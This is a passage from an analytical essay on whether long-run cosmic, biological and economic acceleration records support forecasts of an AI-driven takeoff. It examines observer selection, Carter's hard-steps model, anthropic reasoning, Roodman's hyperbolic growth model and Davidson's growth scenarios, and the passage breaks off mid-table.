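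This makes a peak conceivable but doesn't establish when one would occur. A cup left on a table has no new source of order, whereas a society receives a constant supply of energy. Chaisson emphasizes that galaxies, organisms and cities maintain themselves through such flows. The analogy would be much stronger if Modis could show that society was close to a limit on the energy it can use.

Modis also argues from population growth. The number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and he finds that this curve runs 23 to 25 years ahead of his complexity curve, which he notes is about how long a newborn takes to become an adult who can contribute new ideas. If the connection is real, slower population growth should lead to fewer innovations. He grants that the match doesn't prove causation, and since each curve has only one peak, a coincidence is quite possible. Forecasters who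 expect a takeoff also tend to think that AI will do much of the research. If they are right, the number of new ideas would depend less closely on how many people reach adulthood.

### What equal milestones leave out

Even if Modis's dates were perfect, his method couldn't register a change far more important than any before it, because he treats all milestones as about equally important. AI therefore ranks with the printing press and the internet before he fits any curve. If AI transformed the economy within five years and historians treated this as one event, it would count as one more milestone of about the same importance as the others.

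## Does observer selection cancel the evidence?

Observers can only look back on a history that produced them, so our record of past transitions can't contain a failure at any step that observers needed. Likewise, all of a person's ancestors over hundreds of millions of years had children, but many people have none. Anyone who estimated their own chance of becoming a parent from their ancestors' record would badly overestimate it. Observer selection could distort the acceleration sequences in a similar way.

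We could not exist unless life, complex cells and animals had already appeared, so all three must lie in our past, even if each was a fluke. Suppose observers need five transitions, each with a 1% chance of happening before a planet becomes uninhabitable. About one planet in ten billion gets through all five, and its inhabitants look back on five successes out of five. If they use the rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past results, they will put the chance of a sixth transition of the same kind at (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86%, when it is really 1%.

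Observer selection guarantees only that past transitions succeeded. Nobody's existence today depends on an AI takeoff, so people will still be here to notice if one never comes. Past successes are therefore no reason to expect the next transition. They are no reason to rule it out either, since AI may be far easier to produce than the first life was.

Observers also list the events that led to themselves. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) dates the last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal, to at least 560 million years ago. An octopus historian could copy Modis's list up to that point but would then replace mammals, apes and stone tools with events in octopus evolution. The later entries on the human lists follow one branch of life and don't measure the pace of evolution as a whole. This bias resembles the selective memory of the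 historian in the null model, and it would exist even if every transition had been easy.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter argued that people evolved suspiciously late. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and on current estimates the brightening Sun will make it too hot for complex life in roughly another billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than a star's lifetime, most observers would find themselves on a young planet. If it usually took much longer, it would never evolve on almost all planets, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late in the time available. Carter thought this second explanation more likely than a coincidence.

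Carter concluded that our history included at least one hard step, a transition so unlikely that it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution* (2007), he compares this to rolling two sixes in a row with time for only a dozen throws.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy*, worked out what the record of a lucky planet should look like. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed open the two easy locks in about the usual time, but spend only about a quarter of an hour on each of the three hard ones. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take them only 0.2 to 0.3 hours, because anyone slower would have run out of time.

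The same thing happens with hard steps. The chance of a hard step is tiny and constant from year to year, so it's about equally likely to happen at any time in the window. If we keep only the planets where every step happened in order, the dates look like points scattered at random along a line. With n points, the line has n + 1 pieces, including the one after the last point, and each piece has the same expected length:

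expected gap = T / (n + 1)

Here T is the length of the window. Five hard steps in 5.5 billion years give an expected gap of 5.5 / 6, or about 0.9 billion years, between steps, and the same expected time between the last step and the end of the window. The result doesn't depend on the chance staying exactly constant. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to chances that start near zero and rise steadily, and to histories with many branching paths.

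The time left over also limits the number of hard steps. If 4.4 of the 5.5 billion years have passed, the chance that all n steps would finish this early is:

(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

This comes to 33% for five steps, 21% for seven (the figure Hanson got), about 1% for 20, and two in ten billion for 100.

Carter at first estimated one or two hard steps, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. With only one billion left, he raised the range to between four and eight. He favours five, or six if life began on Mars, while Watson (2008) gives a best guess of four. Carter's six candidates are:

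| Candidate | Years ago | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date | Unknown |
| Photosynthesizing bacteria | 3.5 billion | 1 billion years |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.5 billion | 1.3 billion years |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion | 600 million years |
| Large animals | 600 million | 600 million years |
| Human civilization | 0 | About 1 billion years left |

These gaps are roughly even, whereas the gaps in Panov's list, which covers the same four billion years, shrink throughout. But Carter chose his steps with the model in mind. Geologists divide the Earth's history into four eons, two of them about twice as long as the others, and he gave each long eon two steps because the model predicts even spacing. His table is therefore weak evidence for the model. Other writers have chosen different steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution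 of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight published sets of candidates, and only the origin of life and *Homo sapiens* appear in all eight.

### Where the shrinking gaps come from

Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. With five steps, a single gap typically differs from the average by more than 80% of it. Every ordering of five gaps by length is equally likely, so the chance that each gap is shorter than the one before by luck is 1 in 120.

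The gaps between events would also have to shrink from billions of years to decades. If there were five hard steps and the last has just finished, the chance that the fourth fell within the past 6 million years is only about 0.5%, so most of the recent entries can't be hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection couldn't have sped up the evolution of human intelligence uniformly over the last few billion years.

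Observer selection could still shorten the later gaps if catastrophes such as asteroid impacts can undo transitions and the later transitions were the fragile ones. Observers would then be more likely to come from planets where those transitions followed one another quickly, before a catastrophe interrupted them. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add such setbacks to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be limited at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period also gives hard steps more time to happen.

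With that exception, the shrinking must have another source, and its implications for AI depend on which one. The later steps may have been easier. An easy step takes about its natural time, so a short gap would show how easy that step was. This would help a takeoff forecast only if AI were easy too. Hanson thinks no hard step of the trial-and-error kind lies ahead. In *Life Without Hard Steps*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that if people ever spread visibly through space, they will probably do so within far less than a million years, too soon for such a step to occur. His argument relies on a judgement about future technology rather than on the dates of past transitions.

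Feedback would support a takeoff more directly. Carter gives the example of sexual reproduction, which lets large populations evolve much faster by recombining genes. If changes of this kind shortened the later gaps, AI might do something similar by speeding up research. A forecaster would still need evidence that AI speeds up research enough to cause a takeoff. If the gaps shrink only because of how people make lists, they have no implications for AI.

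Hard steps can also hide real feedback. Suppose each step makes the next ten times easier, so the expected waiting times fall from 10,000 billion years to 1,000 billion and then to 100 billion. All three are far longer than the window, so on a planet lucky enough to complete every step in time, the gaps would be about the same length. Even if Carter is right about the spacing of the oldest steps, the underlying rate of evolution could have been rising.

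### How improbable the steps may have been

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of steps and asked how long each would typically take. Because they had very little idea beforehand, they gave the same prior probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes, the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to ten billion billion years.

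They then used rough dates for four transitions: life 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion and human intelligence about now. Their window opens 4.2 billion years ago and closes a billion years from now. To correct for observer selection, they divided the probability of these dates by the probability that all four transitions would happen within the window. This gave the following results:

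| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has about 10^24 stars. The calculation therefore puts 89% on odds so poor that we may well be its only civilization.

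Much of this result comes from the prior. The dates are good evidence against short waiting times, since a step that took a billion years probably doesn't take a million on average. But we can't use them to distinguish a typical wait of a trillion years from one of a quadrillion, because a lucky planet would look the same in both cases. The probability removed from short waits therefore spreads over all the long ones that the prior allows. If no step had a typical wait above about 16 billion years, the calculation would give a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is better than 1 in 10.

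Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low cap unreasonable, because a transition that needs a rare combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. Someone who thinks natural selection usually finds a gradual path could reasonably set the cap well below ten billion billion years. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than another argument about priors, because it would show that life can't be extremely improbable. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't count it as a rare transition.

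If the early transitions were hard steps, the gaps between them are a poor measure of how fast life was changing. The two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells would mostly reflect how long the Earth stays habitable, and the typical wait could be thousands of times longer. Change may then have sped up even more than the lists suggest, but we couldn't tell how much from the dates. This would undermine any forecast that extends a fixed ratio between gaps, such as Panov's factor of 2.67, from the origin of life to the present.

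### If the planet set the pace

Mills and colleagues explain the late appearance of people without hard steps. They argue that the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for people, and that complex cells, animals and people each arose fairly quickly once it could support them. Oxygen is the main example, since large animals need far more of it than the early atmosphere held.

Some transitions seem to have happened only once, possibly because they were improbable. But other lineages may have made the same innovation and left no trace that survives today. Mills and colleagues take this argument from the biologist Geerat Vermeij, according to Centauri Dreams.

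They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-step model, which they don't claim to have disproved. If they are right, Earth-like planets should commonly pass through the same atmospheric stages as Earth, and signs of technology should be common on those that are old enough.

Hanson accepts that any single transition could have been delayed until conditions were right. But he objects that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict both facts, which he would otherwise consider a remarkable coincidence. The even spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it depends on which transitions we count. The remaining time is harder to adjust, but it is only one data point.

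He also points out that we see no civilizations elsewhere. If everything up to human technology is likely on planets like ours, something very improbable must lie between our present stage and a civilization visible across space. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) likewise treats this absence as evidence for hard steps. It also says complexity may need many innovations, each of which takes time but leads predictably to the next. Complex life could then take a long time to evolve without needing much luck.

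Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that one transition was impossible until oxygen reached high levels 800 million years ago, and another until vertebrates lived on land 340 million years ago. Faster rates became more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on odds below 1 in 10^12. That figure again depends on a prior that allows extremely long waits, so it's unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that the steps were hard.

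If Mills and colleagues are right, the past successes weren't flukes, and forecasters would have less need to correct for observer selection. But the acceleration argument would still lose its support from early evolution, because the billion-year gaps would reflect how slowly the Earth's surface changed rather than life's capacity to innovate. Later gaps could be shorter because life no longer had to wait for oxygen, which is no reason to expect another speed-up now.

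Some of the delay may still have involved feedback. Bacteria produced the oxygen, and Carter reports a theory that sexual reproduction later helped it build up, because more varied organisms buried more carbon when they died. If so, life created the conditions for its own next stage. This feedback took hundreds of millions of years, so it isn't a helpful guide to the speed of AI research.

### What our own existence can tell us

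The same bias affects the popular argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, probably before long. Shulman and Bostrom reply that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produced intelligence, everyone able to consider the argument would live on a planet where it had happened.

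How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, and philosophers haven't agreed on a rule. The self-sampling assumption is that observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers in some reference class. The self-indication assumption is that they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use a story about a fair coin to compare self-sampling and self-indication. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the setup and learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. A room number of 10 or lower is certain on heads but has a 1-in-100 chance on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. If self-indication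 is added, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The low room number exactly cancels this advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

The two rules give very different answers when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling, the bare fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because every evolved civilization observes that it evolved. Self-indication raises the probability of easy evolution relative to the extreme alternative by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence against it. But it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if evolution were that easy, most civilizations would arise earlier in their planet's life than ours did.

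Self-indication would make past success rates more trustworthy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that it would overturn their conclusion, but object that it would also overturn any other scientific result that implied fewer observers. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who gives the slightest probability to an infinite number of observers like us would have to become certain of it. These are serious objections, so it would be unwise to base a forecast on this rule alone. Neither rule helps predict how fast AI would improve.

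Under self-sampling, we can still learn from abilities that evolved more than once, because observers needed them to evolve only in their own ancestors. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became clever on separate branches, and some of them learned to use tools. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which the branches share, or the later evolution of human-level intelligence, which happened only in our lineage. A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't easily extend to human-level thinking.

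### Whether the most recent steps escape

The evolution of humans from apes matters most to the AI debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that natural selection improved ape brains without needing ever greater effort for each gain. He takes this as evidence that AI could keep improving itself. If human intelligence was a fluke, this evidence would be misleading.

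Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, answers that hard steps should take hundreds of millions of years each, so he thinks there was too little time for one between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens*. He considers a hard step improbable even in the roughly fifty million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, and more plausible between spiders and lizards.

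Shulman and Bostrom are less strict and allow at most one hard step since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. All eight sets of candidate hard steps that Mills and colleagues compare include *Homo sapiens*. The disagreement depends on when the step first became possible. If it needed something like *Australopithecus*, it has been possible for about 3 million years and would remain so for another 1.1 billion. A single hard step would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, so the chance of one this early is about 0.3%. But if any fairly clever land animal could have taken the step, it might have been possible for, say, 200 million years. The chance of it happening by now would then be about 15%, so its having happened would not be very surprising.

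Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that only a creature much like an ape could have reached human intelligence. The similarity between human and chimpanzee brains somewhat supports this premise, but fossil dates can't confirm it.

Yudkowsky also argues that a step can be hard for evolution and easy for engineers. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely any use, while people can design a whole one in advance. If many different self-improving systems all got stuck at the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse, he suggests that would be one sign that an evolutionary hard step was blocking AI. The first system to get past it might then improve quickly. He has little confidence in this suggestion, and it's hard to apply today, since AI systems can write software but can't do much of what a mouse does.

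Observer selection affects the steps in human history less. Farming began independently in the Near East, China and the Americas, so it was unlikely to be a fluke. People also existed before farming and would have gone on existing without it. The case of the Industrial Revolution is less clear, because it happened once and spread before another society could have started its own. If the reference class includes everyone who has ever lived, it includes people from before the revolution, such as a merchant in 1700. The revolution then wasn't guaranteed by observer selection, so it counts as evidence. If the class includes only people who forecast AI, all of them live after the revolution, so the fact that it happened isn't evidence for them.

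This choice has a modest effect on the rough count based on Hanson's growth modes, which gave about a 30% chance of a new mode by 2100. Dropping the change to industry, along with the farming doublings that led up to it, leaves one change in about 19 doublings and lowers the chance to 24%. Dropping farming too would leave ten doublings of industry with no change of mode, too little to estimate a rate from.

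## Does cosmic and biological history add to economic growth data?

Observer selection does little to weaken the evidence from farming and industry. Both also show up in estimates of world output, which economists have extended back thousands of years. A forecaster who has those estimates may not need cosmic and biological milestones such as the origin of the Milky Way or the first flowering plants. Apart from Hanson's, the best-known forecasts based on past growth use only data from human history.

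### Where the forecasters start

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with Hanson's growth modes but includes only the human ones of hunting, farming and industry. Bostrom says the case for a machine intelligence revolution doesn't depend on fitting curves to past growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also uses Hanson's human eras in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and adds superintelligence as a possible next one.

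The most detailed forecast comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Its model uses no data on life before humans, though the paper opens with a quotation from the French writer François Meyer, who described the upheaval of modern times as the crest of a wave that began with the origin of life. Roodman tested figures back to 1 million BCE but prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because earlier population estimates are so uncertain.

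Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, also thinks that language changed how growth works. Before people could talk, a new technique such as the hand axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever invented it. Language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, let people pass on ideas to anyone who would listen. If he is right, a model of growth through shared ideas shouldn't include the time before language, let alone the Cambrian explosion.

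### A model in which size drives growth

The model describes gross world product with a single equation. In simplified form:

growth rate = s × output^B + d + random shock

Here s and B are constants, and d is a small allowance for losses, such as forgotten skills. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, output would grow exponentially on average. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles, and doubles each time output becomes 3.5 times larger. The model therefore describes hyperbolic growth with chance events added.

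The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In one set of twenty simulated histories, all starting from the actual output of 10,000 BCE, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one history and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

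Roodman explains the effect of size with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, the economy becomes two copies of the original, so output doubles. Both copies can use the existing technology, because any number of factories can use the same idea. If technology also doubles, each copy produces twice as much, and output rises to four units.

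Suppose that people reinvest in proportion to output. In the first generation, each input grew by one unit, from one to two, which raised output from 1 to 4. In the next, each input grows by four, from two to six, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. One more generation takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Most standard models avoid this acceleration and produce steady growth because they assume that technology and the number of workers grow at rates that don't depend on output.

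Fitting the past well doesn't make the forecast reliable. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although infinite output is impossible. Roodman doesn't take this result literally, but sees it as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed. The equation also does badly with output per person. When he fitted it to that data, the median singularity date was before 6600 BCE.

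### What a million more years of data changes

Roodman's tests suggest that older evidence adds little. The median date is 2047 with data starting in 10,000 BCE, and 2041 with data starting in 1 million BCE and the same spacing of recent figures. That six-year difference is well within the margin of error, even though the second record is more than eighty times as long.

The older data also make the model harder to believe. One version, fitted to the whole million years, gives a 97.8% chance that an economy starting in 1 million BCE never takes off. Only one of 99 simulated histories did. Roodman suggests that our ancestors may have been extremely lucky, which observer selection would hide from us, or that the model may leave out too much, and one set of constants can't describe people both before and after language. He is sure the model is incomplete, and it would be odd to infer extraordinary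 luck from an equation we already have other reasons to doubt.

All of this happened within the genus *Homo*, where we can at least count people. Nobody can extend the series to fish or bacteria, because they produced nothing that counts toward gross world product. A forecaster who wants to include them has to measure something else.

### How reliable the old figures are

Even the figures for the last 12,000 years involve a lot of guesswork. Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of output per person, in 1990 dollars. He takes the margins of error from a historical database used in climate research and gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones.

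| Year | Population | Output per person | World output | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion | 100% |
| AD 1 | 168 million | $467 | $78 billion | 75% |
| 1700 | 603 million | $658 | $397 billion | 25% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | $2,104 | $5.3 trillion | 3% |

The $400 figure is an estimate of bare subsistence, not a measurement. Between 10,000 BCE and AD 1, population rises 42-fold and output 49-fold, so nearly all the early growth in output comes from population growth. The output figures therefore can't independently support a population curve such as von Foerster's.

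For most dates before 1500, Roodman fills gaps by assuming income rose and fell with population. This gives the wrong answer for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague because the survivors had more land each, but world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series.

The population estimates aren't independent either, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the premodern numbers, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

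The figures for hunters are less reliable, and Roodman's checks cast doubt on two that Hanson used. One is the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Kenneth Weiss calculated it by multiplying the area people lived in by the number of people per square kilometre, but the product is 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that there was probably a mistake. The other figure, for two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants alive today, and many more may have been living at the time. If there were 9.65 million people in 750,000 BC, the population must have fallen by more than half before farming began, which is hard to reconcile with a steady doubling every 224,000 years.

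### One jump or a long acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show that growth kept speeding up, and that the better evidence from recent centuries fits a single jump around the Industrial Revolution about as well as a long acceleration.

Roodman had tested how much errors in the old figures might matter. He lowered every estimate according to its margin of error, so that the oldest fell by almost two-thirds and modern ones hardly changed. This moved the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising the estimates in the same way moved it to 2043, so the date depends little on the exact level of ancient output. But the test moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it doesn't address Garfinkel's point about whether growth rose steadily or in a jump.

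The series itself gives some support to Garfinkel. We can work out the average growth rate in each period:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–AD 1 | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% |

Growth was slower in the first millennium AD than it had been between 5000 and 1000 BCE, although the economy was many times larger. Taken alone, the rows from 5000 BCE to 1700 look consistent with growth that fluctuated around 0.1% a year. Growth clearly accelerated only after 1700. The low rate in the first row could mean that growth really did speed up when farming spread, but that rate depends heavily on the least certain figure in the series, the population in 10,000 BCE. If 2 million people were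 alive then instead of 4 million, growth in that period would have been almost four times as fast.

Roodman found further evidence of a jump by fitting the model only to data from before each date, then forecasting output at that date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included some of the Industrial Revolution. Nineteenth-century growth therefore exceeded normal fluctuations around the older trend.

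The best evidence on the other side is the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that had long been isolated from one another, which Davidson (2021) cites in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The comparison doesn't depend on growth rates. It ranks the regions by population in 10,000 BCE and by level of technology in 1500, and the two rankings match exactly. The chance of that happening by luck is only 1 in 120. The result fits the theory that more people produce more ideas. But it is weaker evidence than those odds imply, because larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain both their populations and their technology.

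Davidson concludes that this feedback probably mattered over the long run, but that something else also changed around the Industrial Revolution. He adds that a single past jump wouldn't rule out another. But a single jump would give forecasters even fewer cases to work from.

### Three stories about growth to 2100

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asks how likely explosive growth is by 2100. He wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss a colleague's forecast, which put the chance of AI transforming the economy at about 80% by then. He compares three ways of reading the past:

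| Story | Evidence | What it suggests for this century |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Output per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years | Growth stays within a few percent a year or slows down |
| Explosive | World output has grown faster and faster over 10,000 years | Growth passes 30% a year, perhaps within decades |
| Ignorance | Growth has risen before, for reasons that we don't fully understand | Nobody should rule out another rise, or confidently expect one |

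The explosive story is based on growth rates, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise in a still shorter time would bring growth to 30% a year. Davidson gives the standard story more weight for the near future because its data are newer and better, and gives the explosive story more weight over longer periods.

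The ignorance story is the economic counterpart of a weak prior. It assumes only that growth rates have changed a great deal, which would be true whether they rose smoothly or in one or two jumps, so it is less vulnerable to Garfinkel's objections than a fitted curve. Older history adds very little to it, because the Industrial Revolution already shows that growth can speed up.

Extending the growth data from one century to 12,000 years can change the forecast a lot, but going back further to 1 million BCE makes almost no difference. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts forecast that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. They had seen growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but no earlier ones, were not asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out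 of 10. So a century of data leads to a forecast of about 2% growth, while 12,000 years of data can lead to a forecast of a singularity in 2047.

Davidson thinks theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Like Alexander, he points to the feedback between people and technology, which in his account broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising, but it didn't accelerate because each advance took more research than the last. He assigns a probability of about 75% to theories of this kind. They imply that economic growth will slow as population growth does, unless AI systems restore the feedback by taking the place of the missing researchers.

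The long-run record is therefore useful mainly for giving some idea of what might happen if AI could replace workers. A model that assumes the feedback is already working can't predict when AI will restore it. Davidson considers both explosive growth by 2100 and stagnation plausible but far from certain.

He also argues, without using ancient data, that many models economists designed for the twentieth century predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rely mostly on theory of this kind in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They weigh nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but think that high confidence isn't justified. Moll and Imas argued in 2026 against double-digit growth in the near future, and Jones stressed the tasks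 that machines still can't do. Their disagreement with the more dramatic forecasts is about how quickly automation will spread and what will hold it back. A better estimate of the population in 10,000 BCE wouldn't settle that disagreement, and a better date for the first complex cells would help even less.

### The missing acceleration since 1960

Recent growth is the most serious problem for the hyperbola. World output has risen almost 14-fold since 1950. With B at 0.55, the hyperbola implies that the growth rate should have roughly quadrupled, but it fell from about 5% a year in the early 1950s to about 3.5% over the two decades before 2020.

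As a result, the forecast date has been getting later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median singularity date was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it sixteen years later, to 2047.

Davidson uses the same model to estimate when growth will reach 30%, rather than when output will become infinite, and gets a median date of 2043. But the model puts growth in 2020 at 7%, ignoring the pandemic, while the richest economies had recently been growing at about 2%. When he forced the model to start at 2%, the median moved to 2110 or later.

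A simple calculation shows why the starting rate matters so much. If we ignore the shocks and losses, the growth rate itself grows at B times the growth rate. This gives:

years until 30% growth = (1 / current growth − 1 / 0.30) / B

| Growth in 2020 | Years until 30% growth | Date from the formula | Date from the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own figure | 20 | 2040 | 2043, without adjustment |
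| 3.5%, the recent world average | 46 | 2066 | About 2075 |
| 2%, the richest economies | 85 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

The early doublings of the growth rate take most of the time. Going from 2% to 4% takes about 45 years, while going from 15% to 30% takes only six. A model that wrongly starts at 7% therefore leaves out the longest part of the process. The date of 2110 may be too late, though, because it assumes a starting rate of 2%, which is the rate for rich countries, while the model describes the world economy. Starting at the world rate of 3.5% gives about 2075, and even that could be too late if recent growth has been unusually slow.

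Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. His series shows no growth between AD 200 and 500, and a slight fall between 1200 and 1400. As with the merchant of 1700, a long period without acceleration wouldn't have justified ruling out acceleration later. But the current slowdown is different, because we know of a likely cause, falling birth rates, and have no reason to expect that cause to disappear without something like AI.

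### Comparing the two records

The economic record is therefore weak evidence for a date and reasonable evidence that growth rates can change. The cosmic and biological record has most of the same problems and lacks several of its strengths:

| | Economic growth data | Cosmic and biological part of the sequences |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Value of output, estimated from population and income | Dates of selected events |
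| Was the unit fixed beforehand? | Yes, though old values need large assumptions | No, compilers choose the events |
| Independent transitions | Two, or one if growth jumped only once | From one to about a dozen, depending on the list, nearly all on one line of descent |
| Causal theory | More people produce more ideas, which support more people | Different explanations for different transitions, such as rising oxygen or sexual reproduction |
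| Tests on later data | Yearly figures, which the hyperbola has fitted badly since about 1960 | None, because new transitions of this kind take millions of years |

Researchers still have to make some choices when they use a fixed unit. De Long, whose series Hanson used, added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because goods had also improved before 1800 and nobody could say by how much. With data up to 2000, switching to De Long's series moves the median date from 2031 to 2022. Economists can see this adjustment and undo it, but there is no similar correction for someone who thinks Modis should have included the first flying insects.

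The last row of the table may matter most. The economic forecast failed, and its failure pointed to birth rates as the missing part of the theory. We can't test the cosmic and biological trend in the same way. Geologists may revise the date of the Cambrian explosion, but no new biological transition will happen in time to show whether the trend is continuing.

### Counting farming and industry twice

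Farming and industry appear in both the milestone lists and the economic growth data. Modis and Panov each list agriculture and the age of steam, and the same events produce the largest changes in Hanson's growth modes. A forecaster who has already used growth data therefore gets new information only from the milestones that predate humans.

Suppose the economic record has raised someone's probability of another acceleration from 10% to 18%. If they then multiply the odds by a factor for the whole milestone list, they count farming and industry twice, because the economic record already includes both. Treating a popular retelling as new evidence is the same mistake.

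After accounting for the economic record, they should ask how much more probable the pre-human entries are if economic growth will speed up again than if it won't. If the answer is a factor of 1.1, the estimate rises from 18% to about 20%. A factor close to 1 seems reasonable because selective lists, hard steps and slow changes in the atmosphere could each produce much of the early pattern, and none of them depends on whether growth will speed up again. The factor could even be below 1, since Hanson's brain era gives later dates for the next growth mode than his human eras do.

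### Do biological and economic transitions belong together?

Pre-human history could still matter if biological and economic transitions were examples of the same phenomenon, because we would then have more than one or two past cases to forecast from. Roodman suggests a link when he calls language the first new medium since DNA that could express almost anything. Genes and sentences both store information in long strings of simple parts, and both let improvements build up.

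This gives a sensible but very small reference class. It contains DNA and language, which are billions of years apart, and leaves out farming and industry. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry lists seven major transitions in the history of life, also ending with language. Roodman notes that most of them occurred when competing units such as genes, cells or animals joined together. A forecaster could argue that AI belongs on either list, but neither includes a past change in economic growth, so neither shows how often such changes occur.

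Putting everything in one class would make more sense if the biological cases helped to predict the economic ones. We can try this with the Industrial Revolution, using Hanson's figures. On his account, the farming economy doubled about seven times, once every 900 years, so it began around 4800 BC. Suppose a forecaster in the farming era had assumed that farming would last as many doublings as an earlier era, and that the next speed-up would be as large as an earlier one:

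| Earlier era used as a guide | Doublings | Speed-up that followed | Predicted date of industry | Predicted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 9 | 250-fold | About AD 3300 | 3.6 years |
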